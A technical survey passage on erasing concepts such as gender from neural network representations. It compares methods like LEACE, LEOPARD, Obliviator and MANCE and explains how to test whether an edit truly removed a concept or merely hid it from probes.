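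After the first round the old probe gives every input the same score, but a new one often still works. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, analyse a simple case. Let S and N be independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The concept is the sign of S, and the representation is

X = (S + N, N).

Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives S, so the best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, −1). Deleting that direction leaves only the component along (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. A new probe that uses the sign of this sum is right 64.8% of the time. INLP therefore needs a second round, which deletes the only direction left. This removes the concept along with N, which is unrelated to it.

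### Equal class means in one step

*LEACE* avoids this loss by looking at class means instead of probe weights. Let μ be the mean of all vectors, Σ their covariance matrix and δ the difference between the two class means. For a concept with two values, LEACE computes

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ.

The expression in square brackets is a number whose average is exactly 1 higher in one class than in the other. Subtracting that multiple of δ therefore moves both class means to the same point, which is the condition for linear guardedness. The edit maps all vectors that differ by a multiple of δ to the same vector. Among the affine edits that make the means equal, LEACE changes the vectors least in average squared distance. It can be computed from the means and the covariance without training, and erasing a concept with K values removes at most K − 1 directions.

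In the example, the class means differ only in the first coordinate, and the formula turns (S + N, N) into (N, N), which removes the concept and leaves N intact. Deleting the first coordinate would give (0, N), which also removes the concept but changes the vectors twice as much. INLP did badly because it deleted the direction the probe uses, (1, −1), instead of the direction along which the means differ, (1, 0).

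With real data, the class means are only estimates, and errors in them leave part of the concept behind. Jin and colleagues generated vectors with 1,024 coordinates, only one of which determined the concept. They deleted the estimated difference between the class means and then trained a new linear probe. The probe's AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.881 when they estimated the means from 100 examples and 0.572 when they used 8,000.

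### How many directions must go

The rank of I − T is the number of independent directions in which an edit by a matrix T changes vectors. Jin and colleagues define the guarding rank of a concept as the smallest such rank for which the edited vectors meet a stated standard, such as independence from the concept. They then consider any invertible linear mixture of S with independent Gaussian variables, such as (S + N, N), for which the guarding rank is always 1. A rank-one edit is enough because it can undo the mixing, set S to zero and mix again. A rank-zero edit changes nothing, so anyone can still recover S by undoing the mixing.

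An invertible map can change the number of rounds INLP needs. If the representation is (S, N), one round is enough, but if it is (S + aN, N) for any nonzero a, INLP needs two. The map from the first representation to the second is a shear, and subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first coordinate undoes it. The shear therefore leaves the information, the guarding rank and the best linear probe's accuracy unchanged. It changes the number of rounds because each round keeps only the part of the representation orthogonal to the probe's weight vector w, and a shear doesn't preserve right angles.

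The count jumps from one to two, but the amount left after the first round grows gradually with a. With a = 0.1, the best linear predictor explains only 0.6% of the label's variance after one round, so INLP might stop there in practice. With a = 1, it explains 12.7%.

In a larger test, the target depended on two of eight hidden numbers. A similar procedure deleted two directions when the mixing was a rotation. When the mixing stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, it deleted all eight in every trial. A version that defined right angles by the data's covariance always deleted two. LEACE also uses the covariance, so mixing the coordinates before or after the edit gives the same result.

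The same thing happens with real representations. Jin and colleagues took vectors from V-JEPA 2, a video model, and deleted ten directions that indicate whether a hand is touching an object. New probes then had an average AUROC of 0.665, down from 0.822. When an invertible map first stretched some directions up to ten times as much as others, the average started at the same value but fell only to 0.776 after ten deletions. The stretched version was more readable in all 25 comparisons.

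The number of rounds depends on the coordinate system as well as the concept, so it can't show by itself how many dimensions a network uses for the concept. It is also a poor guide to how much of a representation an erasure method needs to delete. Researchers have sometimes treated it as the number of dimensions anyway. One recent study of video models, for example, took counts in the tens as a sign that the networks spread physical variables over many dimensions.

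### What equal means leave behind

The guarding rank also depends on the standard. Suppose the vectors lie on two circles around the origin, with radius 1 for one class and radius 2 for the other. The angle is uniformly distributed, unrelated to the concept, and worth keeping. Both class means are at the origin, so linear guardedness requires no edit, and LEACE leaves every vector unchanged. But a probe that can compute a vector's length identifies the class every time. LEACE would also leave the (sn, n) points used earlier unchanged.

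Deleting one direction of the plane leaves the classes partly distinguishable. The remaining coordinate lies between −1 and 1 for the inner circle and between −2 and 2 for the outer one, so a classifier that predicts "outer" whenever the coordinate falls outside ±1 is right 83% of the time. The only linear edit that makes the classes indistinguishable deletes both directions, which also erases the angle.

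Language models store some concepts in ways that LEACE misses. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) applied LEACE to hidden states from the middle layers of 13 models, then trained a new nonlinear probe for each. On short biographies, the probes identified gender with 74.3% accuracy on average, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy reached 88.9% for Llama-3.2-3B.

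A second projection, CovMatch, deletes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. It almost completed the removal for one concept, sycophancy, where average accuracy fell from 69.3% after LEACE to 56.3%, close to the 56.0% from guessing. For gender, accuracy fell only to 68.7%. The gender classes must therefore have differed in more than their means and those two directions of variance.

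### Gathering the concept before deleting it

In the two-circles example, the distance from the origin alone determines the concept, but it isn't a linear coordinate. An edit can remove the concept by switching to polar coordinates, setting every vector's distance to 1.5, and switching back. The change of coordinates is invertible and removes no information. Setting the distance to a constant removes the concept because it merges each inner point with the outer point at the same angle. The edit preserves the angle completely, which is the most that perfect removal can keep.

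*Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) trains an invertible network to find such coordinates. The network turns an input x into z = [z_u, z_b], where z_b is a small block meant for the concept and z_u holds everything else. A second network is trained to predict the concept from z_u, while the first is trained to prevent this. Training also pushes the distribution of each coordinate towards a bell curve centred on zero, which makes zero a neutral value.

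So far the network has only redistributed the information. Null-sampling then sets z_b to zero and runs the network backwards, so all inputs with the same z_u give the same output. Because the backward step is also invertible, that output carries the same amount of information about the concept as z_u.

The experiment tested this on photographs of celebrities, with gender as the concept and 12,288 numbers per image. A classifier was trained to recognise smiles on images in which gender and smiling coincided perfectly, so it could have learned to recognise gender instead. The test images had no such pattern. The table shows how the result depended on the size of z_b. The gap is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier predicted "smiling".

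| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 60% | 63 points |
| 5 or 10 | 84% | 12 points |
| 30 | 74% | 23 points |
| 50 | 68% | 27 points |

A classifier trained on unedited images had an accuracy of 61% and a gap of 63 points, so zeroing one or three coordinates achieved nothing. The network evidently couldn't fit the information about gender into so few coordinates. With 30 or 50, z_b can also hold other information, so zeroing it can destroy information about smiling.

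Since the output is an image, people can see what the edit changed. Makeup, hair length and skin tone often changed along with gender because these features are correlated in the data. The images can't show whether the removal is complete. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that the first network may learn to get past the second without removing the information, and they used up to ten opposing networks with occasional restarts to make this harder. A 12-point gap also remained in the best case.

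### LEOPARD: choosing the directions by matching distributions

LEOPARD, a method by Saillenfest and Lemberger, keeps the edit linear but sets a stricter goal than equal means. It looks for an orthogonal projection that gives the two classes the same distribution. The user chooses how many dimensions, r, to keep. The projection is P = UUᵀ, where U has r orthonormal columns and is adjusted during training.

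The training objective measures the difference between the classes by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If x and x′ are random vectors from one class and y and y′ from the other, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

The first two terms are the average similarity within each class, and the third subtracts the similarity across classes. With this k, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD estimates it from batches of a few thousand vectors and sums over five values of σ. The smallest σ is an eighth of the average distance between vectors, so differences on a much finer scale hardly affect the objective.

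The plain version has trouble with strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also built a "cascaded" version that first deletes what LEACE would delete. They tested both on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for short biographies.

| Dimensions kept | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (original) | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150, cascaded | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50, cascaded | 54.1% | 54.1% |
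| 10, plain | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| None (guessing) | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Keeping 50 dimensions instead of 150 lowers accuracy by 1.8 points on gender and 11.4 points on profession. The last directions that leak a little about gender evidently also carry a lot of other information. The plain version with 10 dimensions leaks more about gender than the cascaded version with 150, so deleting more directions doesn't make up for choosing them badly. On the same vectors, FaRM and KRaM leak slightly more than the cascaded version with 150 dimensions and keep much less information about profession. However, both hide gender better than LEOPARD when measured by the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels with a probe's help.

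A user who can tolerate more leakage can keep more dimensions. With 250 dimensions, profession accuracy was 70.1%, and the total difference between men and women in how often a classifier predicted each profession fell from 0.57 to 0.40. With 50 dimensions, this difference fell to 0.29.

The severity of the trade-off depends on how the network stores the concept. For GloVe word vectors, keeping 125 of 300 dimensions reduced accuracy on binary gender to 51.8%, while the correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. KRaM's correlation was 0.58. For tweets, LEOPARD kept only 15 of 300 dimensions, yet dialect could still be predicted with 57.2% accuracy, and accuracy on sentiment was 70.2%. FaRM did better on both, with 53.7% for dialect and 73.9% for sentiment. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear edits. The two circles are an extreme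 case, in which a linear edit has to delete everything but a nonlinear edit only has to delete the radius.

An orthogonal projection preserves only the part of each distance between vectors that lies in the kept directions. They also argue that it preserves the whole distance, but if it did, different vectors would stay different and the projection would remove nothing.

### Obliviator: removing nonlinear dependence step by step

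Older kernel methods apply a fixed nonlinear map to the vectors and then delete directions linearly in the new space. As Akbari and colleagues point out, this protects only against linear adversaries in that space, and an adversary who applies a further nonlinear function can still succeed. Their own method, Obliviator, aims for vectors that no smooth function can link to the concept. It measures the dependence with HSIC, the same criterion that the conditional autoencoder uses, and alternates between two steps:

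1. A small network learns to transform the vectors so that their HSIC with the concept falls. At the same time, the objective rewards dependence on the original vectors and, if task labels are available, on those labels.
2. Among smooth functions of the network's output, the method finds those that correlate most strongly with the content to be kept, subject to having no covariance with the concept. These functions become the new coordinates, and the method discards the rest.

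The network's hidden layer has 256 units and BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, so the network merges vectors along at least 512 directions. The second step can merge more, but neither step guarantees that two real texts get the same vector. Akbari and colleagues note that a deterministic edit may only shuffle the samples of the two classes, which can be invertible, and that true erasure requires the two classes' distributions to match.

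One of their experiments shows how easily such a rearrangement can be mistaken for removal. They trained a deeper network in one go instead of alternating. Neural-network probes for gender then performed at chance, but a support vector machine, a classifier that can learn very intricate boundaries, was about 80% accurate. After the second step reduced the number of dimensions, the neural-network probes also reached about 80%. Reducing dimensions can't create information, so the probes had failed earlier because they were difficult to train.

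They therefore judged the full method by the accuracy of the best of ten adversaries, seven of them support vector machines. That accuracy fell to chance on all three datasets. On the biographies, the best older method left it 8 points above chance for BERT's standard vectors and 14 points above for a version fine-tuned to predict professions. They also trained a network with five hidden layers on the erased vectors, and its accuracy was little better than chance even on its training examples. The classes must therefore overlap closely, at least as far as that network can distinguish them.

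Removing the last of the gender information takes most of the time. With BERT's standard vectors and no profession labels, lowering accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 60% took about 157 seconds, and lowering it from 60% to chance took another 324 seconds. With the fine-tuned vectors, going from 63% to chance took about 70 of the 73 minutes.

How much other information an erasure removes depends heavily on the data. In a test on tweets, half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones were in African-American English. Reducing accuracy in predicting dialect to 55% lowered accuracy in predicting sentiment only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Some of this loss is unavoidable when the concept and the task are correlated. Akbari and colleagues add that a skewed sample gives a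 biased estimate of the dependence, which makes it harder to find an edit that preserves accuracy on the task.

The original model also matters. On vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, with profession labels available, Obliviator reduced gender prediction to chance with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. The loss was much greater with BERT, so part of it came from how BERT mixes the two attributes rather than from the real-world correlation between them.

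### MANCE: small steps near the data

Real hidden states occupy only a small part of the space of possible vectors. Avitan and colleagues assume that they lie near a curved surface of much lower dimension, a manifold. They propose that edits along this surface damage other content less than edits that leave it. Their method, MANCE, makes 60 rounds of small changes:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the current vectors, starting afresh every eighth round.
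2. For each vector x, compute the direction in which a small change would affect the prediction most.
3. Find the original vectors nearest to x and the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the first direction that lies along these, with more weight on those where the neighbours vary more. Rescale the result to a vector u of length 1.
4. Replace x by x − λ(uᵀx)u. The number λ makes the length of the step a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours, but it can't exceed 64.

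The strongest version, MANCE++, applies LEACE and CovMatch first. Avitan and colleagues compared the methods in 39 settings, pairing each of the 13 language models with each of three concepts. In each setting they also measured accuracy on a control task, such as predicting profession when the concept was gender. The table gives each method's average leakage, in percentage points above guessing, when the method may lower accuracy on the control task by at most 1 or 5 points. Each average covers only the settings where the method stayed within the limit, and the number in brackets is how many there were.

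| Method | Leakage, limit of 1 point | Leakage, limit of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |
| MANCE++ with steps in any direction | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |

The last row supports staying near the data. Steps of similar strength in unrestricted directions leaked more and exceeded the limit more often. For gender, which is closely linked to profession, MANCE++ reached chance in 12 of 13 models with a 5-point limit, while Obliviator did so in none. Obliviator's figures are less certain because another table in the same paper has it within the 1-point limit in only 13 settings. MANCE takes about eight minutes per setting, while Obliviator takes less than half a minute, and MANCE must look up neighbours for every new input.

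The zero for MANCE++ is weaker evidence than it looks. For each method, Avitan and colleagues reported the round whose test result was closest to chance, which favours methods with many rounds. Their probe was also a small, briefly trained network that sometimes missed information that was there. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, it detected no gender information after LEACE (53.9% accuracy), but reached 60.6% after LEACE and CovMatch together. The second projection can't have added information, so the probe must have missed some after LEACE alone.

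It is also unclear whether the small steps merge any vectors. Let t = uᵀx be the component of a vector x along u, and let c be the length of the step. Unless λ hits its upper limit, the step changes t to t − c if t is positive and to t + c if t is negative. Two vectors with the same u and c can then merge only if their components are on opposite sides of zero and exactly 2c apart. For example, 1.5c and −0.5c both become 0.5c. At least one of the two components must be c or more from zero, which means a λ of 1 or less. But λ averaged about 29 in the experiments, which means that many components were much smaller than c. For components smaller than c, the step moves each vector to the other side of zero, and an observer who knows u and c can reverse it.

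This calculation simplifies the method, because u and c vary from vector to vector, and two vectors merge only if they also agree in every other coordinate. LEACE and CovMatch do merge points along up to three directions. Beyond that, the evidence for removal is that probes failed, and Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed probe, not as guarantees.

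## Testing whether an edit removed a concept or hid it

When probes fail on edited vectors, as they did after MANCE, either the edit removed the concept or the probes failed to detect it. A probe that succeeds proves that information remains. Showing that little or nothing remains is harder because it requires a calculation that covers every possible adversary, which most erasure methods don't provide.

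### Frozen and retrained probes

A frozen probe is trained on the original vectors and then applied unchanged to the edited ones. It can fail merely because the edit moved the vectors, as it did when an edit swapped two of the four biographies. A test for removal therefore needs a new probe trained on the edited vectors.

Simai and colleagues ran both kinds of test on hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, using edits meant to make toxic prompts look harmless. The edits were mean matching, which shifts one class's average to the other's; MiMiC, which also matches the covariances; and activation addition, which adds a steering vector.

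| Edit | Toxic states that the frozen probe called harmless | Accuracy of a new probe for the original toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 86.8% |
| Mean matching | 79.5% | 99.2% |
| Activation addition | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| MiMiC | 93.7% | 71.3% |

After activation addition, the frozen probe misclassified almost every state, but a new probe classified them all correctly, doing better than on unedited states. Applying the same affine edit to every state shouldn't make the states easier to classify, so the two classes probably received different shifts, which would have added information about the label to the states.

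The same thing happened with gender in Llama-2-7B. After the three edits, the model's output layer favoured words of the other gender for 81% to 93% of the states. New probes identified the original gender with 89% to 99% accuracy, up from 78% before the edits.

The output layer is itself a frozen probe. A frozen test is the right one when nobody will retrain the system that receives the edited vectors, because what matters then is how that system behaves. Someone who only wants a chatbot to stay polite, for example, may need no other test. But an employer who trains a new screening model on edited vectors is in effect training a new probe, so a frozen test is not enough.

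A frozen probe's score can also prove that information remains if it is far below chance. If the probe has 10% accuracy on a balanced binary concept, reversing its predictions gives 90% accuracy.

### How many bits a successful probe proves

As with unedited vectors, subtracting a probe's cross-entropy from H(A) gives a lower bound on the information about A that remains after the edit. The cross-entropy must be measured on examples the probe did not see in training.

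For a balanced binary concept, H(A) is 1 bit, so a held-out cross-entropy of 0.9 bits shows that at least about 0.1 bit of information about the concept remains, and possibly the full bit. If only 10% of texts have the concept, H(A) is 0.469 bits, and a probe with a loss of 0.9 bits does worse than always predicting a 10% probability.

Accuracy gives a separate bound. If a classifier is wrong about a balanced binary concept with probability e, then

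I(Z;A) ≥ 1 − h(e), where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

Someone who knows the classifier's answer only needs to learn whether it was wrong, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. The cross-entropy and accuracy bounds can disagree. The linear classifier that was right for three of the four (sn, n) points had a cross-entropy of 1.44 bits, which doesn't show that any information remains, but its 75% accuracy shows that at least 0.189 bits do. It is worth computing both bounds, or rescaling an overconfident probe's probabilities on separate data before measuring its loss.

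Some papers instead report a description length. Hewitt and colleagues explain that this is the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the concept labels, so it also measures how hard the probe is to specify. Saillenfest and Lemberger use it alongside accuracy to evaluate LEOPARD. A longer description shows that the concept has become harder to learn, which an invertible edit can also cause.

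### Adversaries from outside the training family

When one probe fails to recover a concept, a stronger one may still succeed. Balunović and colleagues demonstrated this on Adult, a dataset of census records. They used three methods that train an encoder against a family of adversaries, then attacked the resulting representations with adversaries from outside that family. The figures are the adversaries' accuracies in guessing the sensitive attribute.

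| Method | Adversaries of the trained kind | Other adversaries | Computed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| LAFTR | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

MaxEnt-ARL appeared to leak nothing when tested with its own adversaries, but it leaked the most under stronger attacks. LAFTR had trained against networks with a single hidden layer of eight neurons, and a network with three layers of 200 broke it. Simple preprocessing of the representations was enough to break the other two methods. Preprocessing can't add information, so the original adversaries must have missed information that was already there.

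Fair Normalizing Flows' upper bound on an attacker's accuracy is only as reliable as the density estimates used to compute it, but the strongest attack stayed below that bound. The tradeoff was lower task accuracy, at 84.4% compared with about 86% for the other methods.

Hiding can also arise without training against a probe. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied a small network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They first trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, then trained only the other 15 outputs. The vector of weights that carries the suppressed feature into the four numbers shrank in length from 0.2 to 0.0025. A linear probe for that feature then had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance.

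Boosted decision trees, a more flexible kind of classifier, still scored 0.718 on the same four numbers, down from 0.931 before the suppression. When Samanta and colleagues added noise one tenth the original size of the hidden state, their score fell to 0.506. The feature had survived the suppression as a component small enough for noise to mask.

### Using the edit itself

A tester who has the edit can do more than train probes on its output. The following order starts with the cheapest checks:

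1. Look for merging. Run the edit on many different inputs and see whether any two with different concept values get the same stored output.
2. If the edit has an inverse, apply it and then use the original probe.
3. Train several kinds of probe on the edited vectors, with increasing amounts of data.
4. Train a network to predict the original vector from the edited one.
5. Look for a bound that covers every adversary.

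If a deterministic edit maps no two of the inputs the system will ever process to the same output, it has only hidden the concept. This check is less conclusive when the system will process new inputs, because an edit can remove a concept without merging any of the inputs tested. For example, deleting one coordinate of random points in the plane almost never makes two of them coincide, but it removes a concept that depended on that coordinate alone.

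The second check needs no training, and it recovers the original accuracy after any invertible edit, up to rounding errors. A new probe may not recover that accuracy by itself. For example, new probes did much better after Simai and colleagues undid MiMiC. If the same affine inverse applies to every state, a neural network can include it in its first layer, so the weaker result came from how the probes were trained rather than from a limit on what they could express. For a class-wise invertible map, the tester can apply each class's inverse and see which result looks like a real input.

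### Different probes and more data

The best kind of probe varies by dataset. Simai and colleagues probed the output of their own conditional autoencoder with a four-layer neural network, a support vector machine, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a vector by the training examples closest to it.

| Probe | Gender in biographies | Dialect in tweets, first dataset | Dialect in tweets, second dataset |
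|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier detected the most leakage on the first two datasets but did worse than guessing on the third. On the first set of tweets, a tester using only the neural network would have estimated the leak at 3 percentage points instead of 7.

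A probe's accuracy also depends on its starting weights. In their main experiments, Simai and colleagues train each concept probe three times from different starting weights and use the highest accuracy. Akbari and colleagues likewise report the best of several adversaries. The probe Simai and colleagues use has five hidden layers, whereas much earlier work used one layer of 100 units, which they say makes erasure look more effective than it is.

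The amount of data matters as much as the choice of probe. In the permutation test described earlier, the dependence on dialect appeared only in samples larger than 1,000 tweets. If a probe's accuracy is still rising when the data run out, the experiment has not found the highest accuracy the probe can reach.

An independence test can't replace probes. The permutation test measures dependence with HSIC, and Simai and colleagues point out that HSIC depends on the geometry of the vectors, while mutual information doesn't change under an invertible map. An edit can therefore lower HSIC on a finite sample just by rearranging the vectors.

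### Reconstructing the original vector

Training a probe requires concept labels, which may be scarce. Anyone who can run the edit can use unlabelled text to produce pairs of original vectors X and edited vectors Z, and train a network to predict X from Z. Applying the probe trained on X to these predictions gives a guess at the concept that uses only Z. As with any other probe, its held-out accuracy and loss give lower bounds on how much information about the concept remains in Z.

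Reconstruction accuracy does not measure how much information about the concept leaks through the edit. Suppose a vector has 768 uncorrelated coordinates with the same variance, and the concept depends on only one. An edit that deletes this coordinate removes the concept completely, yet a regression on the edited vectors can still explain 99.87% of the variance of the original vectors.

The edit z = (−1)ᵃx from the Fair Normalizing Flows example loses only one bit, but a regression can't reconstruct x from z. Each z is equally likely to have come from x = z or x = −z, so the best prediction is their average, zero, which explains none of the variance. The test therefore has to end with the concept probe, whatever the reconstruction error is.

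The test also has to withhold the concept label. The decoder in Simai and colleagues' method receives the label together with Z, so its small reconstruction error shows that the other content has survived but isn't evidence that Z still contains information about the concept.

A good reconstruction can identify the input. Suppose the originals come from a known list in which any two entries are at least d apart. If the reconstruction is less than d/2 from the true original, the nearest entry on the list is the right one. When the mean squared error is ε, the nearest entry is wrong with probability at most 4ε/d². With d = 1 and ε = 0.01, an attacker identifies at least 96% of the inputs, and can look up or work out their concept values. Simai and colleagues use the same argument to bound how much of the content worth keeping survives. A failed reconstruction is no better evidence that the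 concept was removed than a failed probe, because an inverse may exist that the network can't learn. RSA encryption, for example, is invertible, but a regression network would not be expected to learn its inverse.

### Controls

Accuracy needs to be compared with at least the majority-class rate, because 63% is chance on the second tweet dataset but indicates a clear leak on the first.

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses balanced accuracy instead. This is the average of the accuracies within the two groups, so chance is always 50%.

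A tester should also check that the probe can find a concept that is known to be present. To do this, the tester can apply a random invertible edit of similar complexity to the original vectors and train the same probe on the result. If the probe fails on these vectors too, its failure on the erased vectors is weak evidence that the concept was removed. For a second comparison, the tester can delete as many random directions as the erasure method did. If that lowers the probe's accuracy just as much, the method has done nothing specific to the concept.

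The held-out examples must be new to the edit as well as to the probe. An edit fitted to a small sample can make the classes match on that sample while leaving them distinguishable elsewhere. The test set must also be large enough to distinguish a small remaining signal from chance. With 1,000 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so 52% could easily be chance.

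Trying many probes raises the chance of a false alarm. If no information remains and each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. To avoid this, a tester can choose the best probe on one set of examples and score it once on another. Testing many candidate representations would likewise eventually produce a pass by luck, so the procedure in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) tests a single candidate on held-out data and doesn't try another if it fails.

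When the concept is correlated with content worth keeping, requiring a probe to do no better than the majority rate is too strict. If women are nurses more often than men, a vector that still encodes profession will also carry some information about gender. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, estimates how much the vector adds about gender beyond what the profession already reveals. One probe receives the profession and a row of zeros, the other receives the profession and the edited vector, and the estimate is the difference in their losses. This also tests whether the vector leaks gender to an observer who already knows the profession.

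Claims to have recovered a concept should also be tested on inputs that lack it. Samanta and colleagues tried to restore their suppressed feature by taking the absolute value of a score that the network cut off at zero. The output rose, which looked like recovery, but it rose more for inputs without the feature, and the AUROC was 0.159. Restoring one earlier parameter of the network instead gave an AUROC of 0.815.

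### Why no set of probes can certify removal

Suppose an edit gives each of a billion equally likely texts its own code, and a separate fair coin flip has fixed each text's concept value. The code determines the concept value, so the mutual information between them is practically 1 bit. But a tester with 100,000 labelled examples learns the values of at most 100,000 texts and can only guess the others, so the expected accuracy on a random text is at most 50.005%, whatever probes the tester uses.

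Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, prove a general version. They compare the statistical distance Δ, the largest difference between the groups that any adversary could exploit, with the difference that a tester can find from n examples. For some distributions the gap is at least

(1 − 1/I)ⁿ,

where I is the χ² mutual information between input and code, a relative of the ordinary kind. With N equally likely texts that all have their own codes, I is N − 1, so the gap in the example is about 0.9999 out of a possible 1. For an invertible encoder of continuous inputs I can be infinite. The ideal adversary then separates the groups perfectly, while every tester with a finite sample sees no difference.

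The failure of many different probes is evidence about ordinary observers only if the edit has kept regularities that a probe can learn. Real concepts, unlike coin tosses, have such regularities. Biographies of women, for example, resemble one another. But an edit trained to defeat probes is unlikely to have kept them, because the training favours outputs without the regularities that those probes use.

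A guarantee becomes possible when the edit has few possible outputs. The FARE method uses a decision tree to sort all inputs into k cells and gives everyone in a cell the same representation. An adversary can then do no more than assign each cell to one of the groups, so there are only 2ᵏ adversaries to consider. By a standard inequality for sampling errors, with n held-out people from each group, the true Δ exceeds the measured one by at most

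√((k ln 2 + ln 20)/n)

with 95% confidence. For 10 cells and 10,000 people per group this is 0.03. For 10,000 cells it is 0.83, which is nearly useless because Δ can't exceed 1.

Jovanović and colleagues use a different calculation, with a confidence interval for each cell, but it also depends on having enough people per cell. Their guarantee requires no assumptions about the distribution of the data or the adversary. They contrast this with Fair Normalizing Flows, whose upper bound relies on density estimates that are reliable only under restrictive assumptions. But their method gives everyone in a cell the same representation, so using few cells discards a lot of other information.

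Adding noise also makes a guarantee possible. Gitiaux and Rangwala add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the code. If no code is longer than R, the expected gap between the true Δ and the one that a suitable tester finds is at most

2 exp(R²/(2σ²)) (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of examples from the two groups. The bound holds in any number of dimensions. With R = 1, σ = 1 and 10,000 examples per group it is 0.07. With σ = 0.1 it is more than 10²⁰, so it says nothing. Their experiments found no strong evidence that the noise made the trade-off between accuracy and fairness much worse.

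An upper bound on the mutual information between the edited representation and the concept would also limit what any adversary could recover. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) relies on the fact that I(Z;A), the mutual information between a representation Z and a group attribute A, limits how differently any later model can treat the two groups. For a balanced binary concept, an upper bound of 0.01 bits would cap every classifier's accuracy at about 56%. A probe can't supply this bound, however well trained, because its loss gives only a lower bound on the mutual information.

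## Edits at one layer and knowledge stored in the weights

The tests for removal assume that an observer sees only the edited vector. Someone who runs the whole model can also see the states at other layers and positions, and the weights. An edit can remove a concept completely from one vector but leave it in those other states and in the weights.

### Information about the input and information from training

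So far, information has meant what a vector reveals about the current input. The weights hold a different kind of information, about the texts the model was trained on. For example, the prompt "Who are Harry Potter's best friends?" doesn't contain the answer. If the model's hidden states encode the names Ron and Hermione, those names came from the weights.

To measure this, treat the fact as a random variable K that could have had other values, and the weights θ as a random variable that depends on K through the training data. The weights then carry I(θ;K) bits about the fact. If the choice of prompt S has nothing to do with the fact or the weights, a hidden state X computed from S and θ satisfies

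I(X;K|S) ≤ I(θ;K),

by the data-processing inequality. An edit to X can lower the left-hand side to zero, but I(θ;K) stays the same because the edit doesn't touch the weights.

Deleting knowledge from the weights doesn't remove information about the input either. When a model that has lost all its knowledge of women's colleges processes a résumé, its states will normally still determine every word of the text, including the name of the applicant's college.

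### Copies at other layers and positions

Suppose the third token of a 20-token prompt is "she" and the model has 32 layers. That token affects the states at positions 3 to 20 in every layer, a total of 18 × 32 = 576 vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that each layer's states together determine the whole prompt.

An edit that deletes gender from the last token's state at layer 10 doesn't change the states at layers 1 to 9 or the other tokens' states at layer 10. At layer 11, the last token can attend to those other tokens, so information about gender can return to its state.

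Editing every position at layer 10 prevents this only if the edited states together reveal nothing about gender. For example, one position could hold a random key and another the gender encrypted with that key, so gender could be recovered only by combining the two. If all the edited states together are independent of gender, the later layers can't recover it from them. Anyone who can read the earlier layers can still find it there. *LEACE* describes a procedure called concept scrubbing, which applies the edit at every layer.

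Later layers can also add facts from their own weights. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified vectors in the weights of Llama 2 that store knowledge about particular concepts, such as Harry Potter. The vectors they selected are in layers 12 to 27, so an edit at layer 10 that leaves the name "Harry Potter" readable affects none of them.

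### Cancelling an inserted matrix

Let x be the output of one layer, and let the next layer begin by computing Wx + b. Now insert an invertible matrix R between the two, so that the next layer receives Rx. With its old weights it computes WRx + b, and the model may produce nonsense. But if one replaces W by WR⁻¹, the layer computes

(WR⁻¹)(Rx) + b = Wx + b,

and the model behaves exactly as before.

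For example, let W = (1, −1), b = 0 and x = (3, 1), so that Wx = 2. Let R add twice the second coordinate to the first, which turns x into (5, 1). The old weights now give 4. The new weights WR⁻¹ = (1, −3) give 5 − 3 = 2 again.

The knowledge in W was therefore intact while the model gave wrong answers. Someone who doesn't know R can estimate it from the original and altered states of the same prompts, as with a reused secret rotation. Transformers usually have a normalization step before the next layer's weights, and multiplying by most matrices before that step gives a different result from multiplying after it. In that case it is simpler to multiply by R⁻¹ immediately after applying R.

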